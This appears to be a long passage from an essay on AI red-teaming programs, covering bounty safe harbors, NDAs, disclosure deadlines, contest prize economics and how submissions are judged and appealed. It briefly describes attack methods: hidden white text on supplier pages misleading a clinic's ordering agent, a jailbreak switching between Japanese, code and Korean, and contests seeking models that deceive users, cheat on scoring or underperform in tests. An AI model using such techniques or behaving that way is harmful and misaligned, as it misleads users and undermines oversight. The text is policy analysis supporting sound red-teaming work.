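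Anthropic's public bounty shows how much can still depend on the host. HackerOne's record of the policy that Anthropic posted on May 7, 2026 doesn't list the AI safe harbor among its protections. Anthropic has its own clause instead, under which it won't take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this power two years earlier. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if people follow its guidelines. It also promises that a change of policy won't affect vulnerabilities already disclosed, though that doesn't help someone still testing when the rules change.

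The bounty pays for flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks. Anyone who encounters a jailbreak can email it to a separate address. It is unclear whether the safe harbor protects someone who deliberately looks for jailbreaks, because it covers research done under a policy that excludes them. An older disclosure program, which Anthropic (2026) closed the same day, had the same problem because it excluded red teaming of the company's models but accepted reports of jailbreaks.

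Anthropic gives clearer permission in more specialized programs. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered invited testers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When that program ended, Anthropic opened a successor, also by invitation. In 2026 it started a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of the safeguards that stop its Fable 5 model from helping with cyberattacks.

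OpenAI also limits jailbreaks to its private programs. Its public Safety Bug Bounty will consider other flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bounty runs on Bugcrowd, so HackerOne's framework doesn't come with it. OpenAI also commissions work from a network of vetted red teamers and chooses whom to ask. Some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

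Choosing testers in advance lets a company tell researchers from attackers, but it also lets the company choose its critics. Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who believed that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its programs, and applicants to access programs often never learned that they had been rejected. These were impressions from 2024, but an independent reviewer would be a simple way to address them.

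### What testers promise in return

Hosts' rules are fairly similar, and most of them protect other people. Under Anthropic's bounty terms, testers must stay out of accounts that aren't theirs, avoid disrupting the service and do no more than is needed to prove a flaw exists. They may not keep data they collect, and must report any they access by accident. They may not trick employees into giving them access, or demand payment as a condition of reporting a flaw. The terms also exclude residents of countries under US sanctions.

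Testers must use a HackerOne email address for any account they create and add their username to the requests they send. This lets the company tell them apart from real attackers, which makes an accidental ban less likely. It also gives the company a record of everything they try.

Contests commonly allow only one account per person, to stop people from entering several times, and forbid automated attacks, to keep the contest open to those who can't write software. Bounties tend to restrict automation more narrowly. Anthropic, for example, forbids tools that generate substantial traffic, and it closes unproven reports from automated scanners or AI systems because they take up its reviewers' time.

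These rules can get in the way of good testing. Ruth had to show that her attack worked at least half the time, and a short script could have repeated it a hundred times overnight. In other cases the rule would forbid the test itself. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways to get past its controls on automation or to evade an account ban, and a tester probably couldn't demonstrate those without automating something or using a second account. A host should say which of its ordinary rules it is suspending for the test, because a tester who has to guess may skip the most useful experiment.

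### What testers may publish

OpenAI's private bounty for biology has the strictest publication terms of the programs discussed here. OpenAI (2026) made it a standing program in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign an NDA if accepted. The NDA for its predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used the same wording.

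Some of these four items are far more dangerous than others. A working prompt could help someone get instructions for making a pathogen, and the model's reply could contain them. A finding might be only that one model's safeguards failed on a certain date. Communications include a tester's emails reporting a flaw and any reply in which the company says it has fixed the flaw or disagrees. On a plain reading, a tester could not tell anyone that OpenAI had ignored a serious report.

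Anthropic's public bounty has looser terms. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have Anthropic's written confirmation, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has nearly the same rule. Neither rule sets a deadline for Anthropic to reply, although the bounty policy also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. If Anthropic can delay publication by not replying, researchers' right to publish is much weaker.

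Anthropic's terms leave researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and the company says it will never try to restrict such reports. This term deserves copying because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. If an NDA covers every prompt and finding, a tester who discovers this could be unable to warn the second company, even in private.

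OpenAI's 2025 contest for its downloadable models, held on the data science site Kaggle, was much more open. When OpenAI announced the contest, it said it would publish a report and release a set of tests based on the validated findings. Entrants could run the models on their own computers, so they did not risk losing an account. Weedon notes that OpenAI had released the models under a license that did not let it revoke access if harms emerged.

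Openness was also less dangerous there because OpenAI asked people to look mainly for behavior such as deceiving users, cheating on a task's scoring or performing worse in what looks like a test. A paper showing that a model cheats on coding tasks doesn't give a terrorist much help. Some findings can still be dangerous to publish even when the models are freely available. If someone had found a way to get weapons instructions from these models, OpenAI could not have fixed the copies already downloaded, and secrecy might have mattered more than usual.

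### When secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strong when a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can withdraw a prompt after it has spread through a few forums, and one misuse could do far more harm than a delayed paper. Jailbreaks can also be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, which a company can often close with an update, because a jailbreak may exploit a general ability that the model needs for legitimate work. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allows for this by letting the company raise the severity rating of a jailbreak it has no near-term way to stop.

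The same scale scores how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public receives the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. This makes sense as a measure of current danger, but it means that a reporter who keeps her discovery confidential lowers its rating, which could make a fix seem less urgent. Anthropic can correct for this by raising the final rating above the calculated one.

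Even when secrecy is justified, it prevents outsiders from checking whether a finding was real or whether the fix works. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak. When the models returned, the company had a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure may well be right, but people who don't know the technique can't test it or tell how easily an attacker could alter the technique to get through.

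Contributors also lose out, because they can't show a secret finding to an employer or build on it in a paper. More seriously, they lose their main way to press for a fix. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who had reported jailbreaks to Anthropic later said publicly that one of them still worked, with exactly the same prompts, after the company had marked it "resolved", and that the company had not answered further reports. This is one person's account, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a fix that worked on one model and failed on the next. But under an NDA that covered findings and communications, the public would not have heard about the problem at all.

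The people who use the product have an interest too. If Ruth's attack works on an agent that hundreds of clinics rely on, other pharmacists would want to know that they should check large orders by hand. A warning that the agent can misread supplier pages would be enough, and they don't need the white text she wrote.

### Deadlines and partial disclosure

Computer security has long dealt with this conflict by setting a deadline. The researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and then the researcher may publish. The usual 90 days would probably suit Ruth's finding. The deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry and Ruth a date when she can warn people, whether or not the developer replies.

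A deadline works less well for a biological jailbreak. If the company still has no reliable fix after 90 days, publishing the prompt could put people at risk to punish the company for being slow. Publishing may be dangerous even after a successful fix, since the technique might work on other models, including downloaded ones that nobody can update. Longpre and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring researchers to keep details confidential where releasing them would break the law. But plenty of dangerous information is legal to publish, so a fair rule would also need an exception based on danger.

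Partial disclosure handles these cases better. After the deadline, a tester could publish the model's name, the general type of harm, the date of the report and whether the company says it has fixed the problem, while withholding the prompt and the model's replies. That would have been enough for the researcher who disputed Anthropic's "resolved" label, and for a tester who wants to list the work on a résumé.

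The best objection is that even a summary helps attackers. An incautious description could tell them where to look for a universal jailbreak. That danger is real, and it would be reasonable for the company to review a summary for hints about the method, provided that it had to reply within a week or two and couldn't remove details just because they were embarrassing. Attackers may also search harder if they learn that a model has a universal jailbreak. This danger seems smaller, because OpenAI already advertises $50,000 for universal jailbreaks, which gives attackers good reason to think that they exist.

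A harder problem is that readers would have to trust the summary. Testers could exaggerate, and companies could claim fixes they hadn't made. A government institute or a university with secure facilities could hold the full details, repeat the attack on the current model and publish only whether it still worked. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent institutions to decide who gets access, and those institutions would suit this job too. They would need money, staff who understand the field and permission from the companies to run the tests. They would also be attractive targets for thieves, which is a good reason to use very few of them for biology.

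OpenAI could do all of this and keep its NDA. The agreement could keep prompts and completions secret for as long as they are dangerous, let testers report the same flaw privately to other developers, and set a date after which testers may say what they reported and how the company responded.

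## How prizes, bounties and hourly pay work out

OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. A tester deciding whether to spend her evenings looking for one needs to estimate her hourly earnings, and most of her hours may produce nothing.

### From a prize to an hourly rate

She can multiply each possible payment by her chance of getting it, add up the results, subtract her costs and divide by all the hours she spends:

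expected hourly pay = (p₁ × V₁ + p₂ × V₂ + … − C) ÷ H

V is the size of each payment and p is the chance of receiving it. C is what the testing costs the contributor, such as a subscription to a model she practices on. H is the easiest to underestimate because it includes the time spent reading the rules, trying attacks that fail, writing reports and disputing rejections.

Suppose Ruth, the pharmacist, spent nine hours over her three evenings and $10 on access to a model. She has a 60% chance of an accepted attack worth $5, a 5% chance of a $300 bonus for being first and a 2% chance of a $500 ranking prize. On average, these pay $3, $15 and $10, or $28 in total. After the $10 cost, she has $18 left, or $2 an hour. That is an average over many people in her position, and Ruth herself will most likely be paid $5 or nothing.

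### How each payment rule works

An hourly wage is the simplest rule, because payment is almost certain. At $30 an hour, Ruth would receive $270 for her nine hours. If the host paid for only six of them, her real rate would be $20 an hour.

When workers are paid per task, their hourly earnings also depend on their speed. In the early Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 to $19 an hour. Workers hired through Upwork got $20 an hour. Neither group's pay depended on whether the model misbehaved.

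A fixed bounty is worth its amount multiplied by the chance of winning it, so the advertised maximum is a poor guide to its value. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new top reward of nearly $172,000 is for exceptional critical flaws, which few testers will find.

Under a first-finder rule, a tester also has to be faster than the others. The security company Cato Networks is offering $10,000 to each of the first three people who break AgentSense, its tool for keeping AI agents from following malicious instructions, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026). The fourth person to break it gets nothing, even if she does the same work as the third. If 30 equally good contestants would all break it eventually, each has a 10% chance of winning $10,000, or an average of $1,000.

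Ranked prizes go to the people with the best results, so an extra success earns a contestant money only if it moves them past somebody else. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, gave cash and travel grants to the teams with the three best attacks and the three best defenses. The security firm CrowdStrike promoted its $100,000 contest, *Agents of Chaos*, with the words "Three Acts. One Grand Prize."

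A shared pool pays contestants the same amount for each accepted break, which is the pool divided by the total number of accepted breaks. A $15,000 pool pays $5 a break if there are 3,000 breaks and $1 if there are 15,000. Contestants therefore can't know how much they will earn per break until everyone has stopped.

The economist Gordon Tullock analyzed contests of roughly this form in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Suppose n equally skilled people compete for the pool, P, each person's breaks are proportional to their hours, and each could earn w an hour elsewhere. An extra hour gets Ruth more breaks but makes every break worth less, including those she already has. She should stop when another hour would add less than w to her winnings. If everyone does this, they will work P × (n − 1) ÷ (n × w) hours in total, and their average pay will be w × n ÷ (n − 1) an hour.

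If contestants could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, two competing for a $15,000 pool would work 375 hours between them and average $40 an hour. Ten would work 675 hours in total and average $22.22 an hour, and a hundred would average $20.20. Doubling the pool would double the total hours and leave the average hourly rate unchanged.

Real contestants differ in skill, and the best ones can do much better than this. Those who enjoy the work or overrate their chances will keep going after the money stops being worth it, which pushes the average below w. The assumption that breaks rise in proportion to hours seems reasonable. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the ratio of breaks to attempts stayed roughly constant throughout a contest on Gray Swan's Arena.

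### The 2025 Gray Swan challenge

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest that combined most of these rules. Contestants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as leaking private data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to fund the $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the money was divided:

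| Category | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Ranked prizes for the most breaks, in three of the four weekly waves and overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Three pools of $15,000, each divided among the breaks made in that part of the contest |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a model on every target behavior in a wave |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
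| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to make a break |

Half the money went to ranked prizes. The largest leaderboard paid the top 100 people overall, with $2,000 for first place. It counted only one break per person for each combination of model and behavior, and ranked ties by speed. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, which equals 44 behaviors on 21 models, so they had probably broken nearly everything they could. Speed therefore decided their order, and the fastest won twice as much from this leaderboard as the slowest.

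Each shared pool paid for only the first 15,000 breaks, so each of those was worth at least $1. Contestants made about 62,000 breaks during the challenge. If all of them qualified, at least 17,000 came too late to earn anything from the pools.

Participants received no payout until their prizes totaled $100, and smaller amounts carried over to future competitions. Someone with 60 breaks at $1 each would have had to win another $40 in a later competition to be paid. The newcomer prize was exactly $100, enough to reach the threshold by itself, but only the first 50 beginners to qualify received it.

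Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 161 prizewinners. The prize money comes to about 9.5 cents per attempt, $2.77 per break and $1,067 per prizewinner. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on the results, reports almost 2,000 participants. About 8% of them won money, and the average across all participants was about $86.

The ten leaders won $53,711.57 between them, or 31% of the total. Only $10,000 of that came from the overall leaderboard. The person who won the most, $9,262.44, finished fourth. The other 151 prizewinners averaged $782.

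Average hourly pay depends on the average time per attempt, counting everything else contestants did for the challenge. It would be $11.46 at 30 seconds an attempt, $5.73 at one minute, about $2.87 at two minutes and $1.15 at five. To reach the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, attempts would have had to average less than about 47 seconds. Pasting an old attack into a new conversation could be that quick, but inventing one usually isn't. The rules banned automation, so contestants had to write and submit every attempt by hand.

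The leaders did much better. They won $5,371 on average, which would be nearly $32 an hour for someone who worked full time for the whole challenge, about 170 hours. For the same hours, the biggest winner, Kameron Bettridge, would have made about $54 an hour. Bettridge was a security engineer at the games company Blizzard and began jailbreaking models for fun, according to *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers*. A salary makes it much easier to enter contests that may pay nothing.

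Other contests on the platform had similarly low averages. Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts in its first contest, in September and October 2024. The prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied had 464 participants.

| Contest | Prize pool | Pool per attempt | Pool per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Arena contest, 2024 | $40,000 | 40 cents | $63 |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | 9.5 cents | about $86 |
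| Prompt-injection contest | $40,000 | 14.7 cents | $86 |

The 2025 prize pool was more than four times as large as the first one, but it paid about a quarter as much per attempt because contestants made 18 times as many attempts. The two rates are only roughly comparable, partly because Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks before counting.

Many contestants never make a break. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red teamers, apparently for a contest in November 2026, of whom 1,179 (26%) made at least one. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 35 of the 163 registered teams got past at least one defense. Some of those teams may have registered mainly to build defenses, so the success rate among serious attackers was probably higher.

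### The $300,000 contest of October 2026

Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises the $300,000 for its October contest as the "largest-ever prize pool". Neither that announcement nor Kahn's report on the launch explains how the money is split.

How the prize money is split matters more to most contestants than the total. If Gray Swan used the 2025 proportions, about $150,000 would go to ranked prizes and $79,000 to shared pools, and ten people together might receive around $94,000. A contestant with 1% of the breaks would receive $3,000 if all the money went into shared pools, but might receive nothing if only the top ten were paid.

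A larger prize pool also doesn't guarantee better hourly pay. By Tullock's reasoning, it mainly attracts more hours of work, unless few people are able to compete. Skilled testers may now be becoming scarce. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged. If so, those who remain should be able to earn more, at least until others learn the skills. But newcomers now have more to learn before their first break, and H should include that time too.

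### An all-or-nothing bounty

Suppose a biologist expects to spend 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would pay $50,000. She could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, so the attempt costs her $10,000 in lost income. To break even, she needs at least a 20% chance of winning, or more if she also spends money on the attempt. If her chance is 10%, her expected pay is $25 an hour before expenses.

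Twenty percent is a demanding figure. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's bounty test of a new defense found a universal jailbreak.

Breaking even on average can also be a bad deal. With a 20% chance of winning, she would work the equivalent of five full-time weeks and have an 80% chance of getting nothing. If she tried five such bounties, and the outcomes were independent, she would have a 33% chance of earning nothing for 1,000 hours of work.

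How much the risk of earning nothing matters to a tester depends on her savings. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth about the same to that person, so losing money hurts more when one has little. On that assumption, a tester with $20,000 in savings would need about a 32% chance of winning to prefer the bounty to the $10,000 she could earn elsewhere, while a tester with $100,000 would need about 24%. An all-or-nothing bounty is therefore a better offer for the richer of two equally skilled testers.

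### What crowdworkers earn

The best evidence on pay for small online tasks comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found most of its early testers. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used a browser plug-in to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour.

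The average client in that study paid more than $11 an hour, but clients who paid less posted far more of the work. Workers were not paid for the time they spent searching for better tasks. They also lost time on tasks they abandoned and tasks that clients rejected. The estimates depend on how Hara and colleagues counted this time, which is one reason to treat the $2 as approximate. The data are also about a decade old.

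Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) measured unpaid time in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*. They recorded 100 Mechanical Turk workers during and between 40,903 completed tasks. The median wage was $3.76 an hour counting only paid work, and $2.83 counting unpaid work too. That is about the drop you would get from one unpaid hour for every three paid hours. Managing payments took the most unpaid time, followed by watching for new tasks.

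Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) argued in *Responsible Research with Crowds* that researchers should pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage where the researchers are based. To do that, a client has to find out how long a task takes, usually by trying it on a few people first. The essay makes an ethical case and doesn't test how higher pay affects the amount of work available. A client with a fixed budget might hire fewer people, though it would pay them properly.

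The contest's average pay looks less unusual in light of these studies. If each attempt took two minutes, the 2025 Gray Swan challenge paid about as much per hour as the workers studied by Toxtli and colleagues earned, but the money was distributed very differently. The median Mechanical Turk worker earned a little, while the median contestant won nothing. Contestants may also have had more fun, and probably far fewer of them relied on the money for living expenses.

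Mechanical Turk wages are also a poor guide to what skilled testers can earn in 2026. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with specialists, said in October 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. Its contractors do many kinds of expert work, so an individual red teamer may earn far less. But a tester who could get a contract near that rate would have little financial reason to enter a contest unless she expected to finish near the top.

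### The case for paying by results

Contests let people prove their skill, so the host doesn't have to know in advance who is good. A company hiring security testers would probably have overlooked the Melbourne lawyer who did so well on the Arena. Contests also reward the quality of the work more than the time spent on it.

Hourly pay would be hard to run for thousands of strangers. A host can see when someone sends a message, but it can't easily tell whether they spent the previous hour working. It would have to monitor people closely, cap their hours or accept some false claims. Prizes avoid this problem because the host pays for results it can check.

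Contests can also lead to better-paid work. By June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) had hired more than ten contractors from Arena participants, as well as several full-time employees. The ten leaders of the 2025 challenge won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Bettridge became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan while keeping the job at Blizzard.

The formula can include these opportunities. If ten of 2,000 contestants got contracts that each raised their income by $20,000, the average contestant's expected return would rise by $100, more than the $86 in average prize money per contestant. But the contracts would go mostly to people who were already winning prizes, so they would do little for everyone else.

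### What the host gets for free

The main objection to contests is that they move the risk of failure from the host to the contributors. A company that employs testers pays them even when they find nothing. In a contest, testers who find nothing go unpaid, although the company could spread that loss over many projects and a single tester can't.

Failed attacks are often valuable in AI testing, which weakens a possible defense of contests, that the host owes nothing for a failed attack because it is worth nothing. Gray Swan ranked models in the 2025 challenge by attack success rate, the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.61%, from 1,918 breaks in 118,905 attempts. The failed attempts are the evidence that the model was hard to break, and contestants supplied more than 1.7 million of them across the whole challenge. The sponsoring labs received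 the full set of attacks, which they could use to test later models.

The prize pool is fixed, so the host also pays contestants nothing extra when they work harder. Each additional attempt lowers the average price per attempt, although running the models still costs money. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the sponsors got more findings from the extra work while the contestants divided the same $40,000.

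First-finder prizes also waste effort. If five people spend a weekend on the same flaw, four earn nothing. A second independent discovery is still useful to the host, because it suggests that attackers will find the flaw too. Rewarding speed makes sense when a flaw is dangerous and the company needs to fix it quickly, but a day's delay matters much less in a month-long contest against simulated agents.

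### Paying for effort that fails

The host could take on some of this risk and still award prizes by paying a participation fee to everyone who made a serious attempt, whatever the result. If half of the roughly 2,000 people in the 2025 challenge had qualified for $50 each, the fees would have cost $50,000, equal to 29% of the prize pool.

A $50 fee would attract people who only wanted the money. The host would need a standard for payment that was easy to meet honestly and tedious to fake, such as requiring attacks on several different behaviors and a short note on what the contestant tried. The notes could also be useful, because a developer can learn which defenses work from attempts that sound promising but fail.

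A guaranteed floor would top up contestants' winnings to a minimum hourly rate. Covering everyone in the 2025 challenge would have been expensive. Even at one minute an attempt, contestants put in 30,000 hours, which comes to $450,000 at $15 an hour. Limiting the guarantee to ten hours a person would reduce the maximum to $300,000, the size of the entire October 2026 prize pool.

A host could more easily afford to guarantee minimum pay if it ran the contest in two rounds. Anyone could enter a short first round for prizes, and the best 200 entrants could then be paid $15 an hour for 20 hours of further testing, at a total cost of $60,000. The first round would still find talented people from other fields, such as law. People who failed to qualify would get nothing, but they would have spent an evening or two on the contest instead of a month.

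Stipends suit bounties that demand weeks of specialized work. If the biologist received $5,000 before starting her 200 hours, she would need a 10% chance at the $50,000 to break even, instead of 20%. If she had $20,000 in savings, she would need about a 17% chance instead of 32%, on the same assumption about wealth. Twenty such stipends would cost the company $100,000, and some recipients would find nothing. An applicant could also take the money and do very little, so the company would have to choose recipients carefully, perhaps by asking for a short plan or looking at past work.

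The SaTML contest offered travel grants, but only to winners. Paying some of that money at the start would have helped people who couldn't spare the time to compete, though it would have left less to reward the best work. Nobody seems to have tested which way of dividing the money produces more findings for the same total. A platform that runs several contests a year could find out by paying participants a fee in some of them and comparing the results.

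Other improvements would cost almost nothing. A host could publish the full prize split before the contest starts, along with how many people entered its previous contest and how many won money. It could also pay out small balances on request, minus the transfer fee, so that a contestant owed $60 would not have to enter again to collect it. Gray Swan's summary of the 2025 challenge gives attempts, breaks and dollars, but not the hours contestants spent. A short survey of contestants, including those who gave up, would let future entrants estimate their likely hourly earnings.

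## Who judges a submission, and how a rejection can be contested

Ruth's 60% chance of having an attack accepted includes both the chance that her white text works and the chance that a judge agrees it does. The judges are usually the host's own staff or people the host has picked, and they may have only a few minutes to review her report.

### Where a good submission can fail

Triage has to be fast because most submissions are rejected. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free data-transfer program curl, describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) a team of seven maintainers who usually replied to a security report within an hour and quickly dismissed most of what they received. A fast reader can miss a good finding because the report has clumsy English or an unfamiliar layout. A good finding can also be lost when it's unclear which program covers it. OpenAI's safety and security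 bounty teams triage reports together and may move a report from one program to the other, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That helps Ruth if she picked the wrong program, but not if each team thinks her report belongs to the other.

A judge reproduces an attack by repeating it and checking that it works. This is harder with AI than with most software because a model can respond differently to the same input. If Ruth's attack works 60% of the time and the judge tries it ten times, it has a 17% chance of falling short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. With a hundred tries, the chance of a wrong rejection falls to about 2%. The host may also have updated the model since she tested it, so her attack could fail because somebody has already fixed the flaw, possibly because she reported it.

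The severity rating often sets the size of the reward, so the host has a financial reason to rate low and the reporter to rate high. Reporters do exaggerate, and Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. But a judge who doesn't know the field can also underrate a finding. A security engineer might see a tripled medicine order as a billing error, while Ruth knows that the drug is scarce and that other clinics will run out. curl's team discusses the rating with the reporter, which would at least give Ruth a chance to explain this.

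A duplicate check protects the first person to report a flaw, but later contributors have to trust the host's judgment that their reports are duplicates. If the host tells a contributor that someone reported the flaw a week earlier, she can't see that report, and it may describe a different flaw with similar symptoms. The host could give her the date of the earlier report and explain why one fix would stop both attacks.

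The decision depends on the program's criteria, which may be vague or may have changed while the contributor was working. An appeal could correct a mistake at any step, but some programs don't allow one.

### Two days of judging at DEF CON

At DEF CON in August 2024, a panel had two days to judge reports of flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The event, Generative Red Team 2, had 495 participants, who submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective.

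A flaw report is a documented argument that a system departs from what its maker says it does. OLMo's maker had set out its claims in a model card, a document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. The organizers deliberately included claims that the model couldn't meet, such as that it would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The judges' criteria were significance (the flaw had to matter), evidence (the data had to support it) and consistency (the behavior had to contradict the documentation).

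The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, so the developer was ruling on complaints about its own product. Two arrangements made this less worrying. The software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't show only the failures. Volunteers also acted as ombuds, who took the participants' point of view and helped them get their reports accepted.

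McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel gave a report a full review only if it passed quicker checks. It returned most reports at the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a failure the panel already knew about. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic problem, since any model fails sometimes and one harmful answer might be chance.

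This frustrated a participant whom the paper calls the security engineer, who kept submitting single prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards. On the first day the panel added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and offered $500 for systematic flaws. The security engineer began to earn money, but people could mass-produce jailbreaks, so at the end of the day the panel stopped accepting them for the $50 bounty. He relied heavily on jailbreaks and was frustrated again. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate more general failures. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work", and left with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

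McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without the early $50 payments and the higher standard that followed. That is plausible, but the judges chose a winner as their example, and people who left after one rejection might remember the event differently. The second change could also have been unfair to anyone who had spent the evening preparing jailbreaks under the old rule. A host that has to close a category should give a few hours' notice and pay for qualifying reports it has already received.

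Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for best single submission and described it in a CSET blog post. He earned his first bounty with a jailbreak that switched between Japanese, computer code and Korean. From the second day, submissions had to be in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. The rule was practical, but it excluded a kind of attack that had just worked. It would also discourage people who test best in their own language.

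Shea-Blymyer then asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist, and it summarized them anyway. The judges told him he was close to a larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts instead of eight. He wrote 12 more and won the bounty. A stricter panel could have rejected the report, since another Allen Institute document already ruled out using the model for legal advice. Participants hadn't seen that document, and the panel accepted the finding and changed the model card.

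The panel also found that the organizers had connected WildGuard, a separate model that screened requests for harm, more permissively than the judges expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the reply. Participants didn't know about this choice, and many of their reports reflected it. McGregor and colleagues concluded that developers should document the whole system, since that is what people test.

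They would keep a reward for single examples but limit it. They also suggest publishing successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, so newcomers can see what the judges want. Participants should be able to label each reply as harmful or harmless instead of explaining their ratings in a block of text.

The judges could consult legal experts, but they doubted that a panel could cover every field. They advise developers who can't judge reports about a particular use of a model to consider prohibiting that use. By that standard, a company with nobody able to judge Ruth's report about medicine orders may not be ready to sell its agent to clinics.

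McGregor and colleagues say the event would not have succeeded without judges who could talk to participants in person. Shea-Blymyer and the security engineer both won their largest awards after such conversations. Online programs usually have many more entrants and no in-person help desk, so they need another way to correct mistakes.

### Final decisions, discretion and second opinions

In June 2025 the general terms of Gray Swan's Arena stated that "All decisions of judges are final." Unless a challenge had its own rule, the terms also barred contestants from discussing jailbreaks until the host had awarded all the prizes. Until then, a contestant whose attack was rejected couldn't ask others whether the judges had accepted a similar one.

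Contest hosts have a good reason to make decisions final at some point, because reversing one decision in a ranking or a shared prize pool changes what other people should receive. But this justifies only a deadline for appeals. A host could publish provisional results, hear objections for a week and then pay.

OpenAI's safety bounty gives the host more power. It pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear steps for fixing them, but SecurityWeek notes that decisions and amounts are at the company's discretion. Contestants can at least use a contest's published rules to show that a final decision was wrong, but it is hard to say what a wrong decision would be when payment is discretionary. OpenAI needs some discretion because nobody can list every AI failure in advance, but it could still publish a payment range for each level of severity and give reasons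 when it pays less.

curl judges more openly, though it no longer pays for reports. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises that a human will acknowledge each report and that the team will explain any rejection. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public, where anyone can comment on the assessment. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, says the team can reassess a report if someone objects with a convincing argument. The same people decide again, but this time others can see whether they answered the argument.

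People who report software flaws can also appeal to outsiders. CVE is a public catalog of security vulnerabilities, and the curl project normally assigns the entries for its own flaws. If it refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal within the CVE program, and someone else can issue the entry. Stenberg says this is why curl can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, so the right to appeal also protects reporters who never use it. McGregor and colleagues want a similar public database for AI flaws.

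Disputes over dangerous jailbreaks should not be judged in public. Even curl keeps serious vulnerabilities private until it has dealt with them. A government institute that kept and retested secret jailbreaks could hear these appeals too. The UK AI Security Institute has the skills to do this and doesn't sell the models. If it helped design a contest's judging, though, a different team should hear the appeal.

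Reviewing appeals could cost little. If contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge had appealed one in every thousand of their 1.8 million attempts, and each appeal had taken ten minutes to review, reviewers would have needed 300 hours. At $50 an hour, that would have cost $15,000, or about 9% of the prize money. A host could limit frivolous appeals by allowing each contestant only three unsuccessful ones, as tennis does with challenges to line calls.

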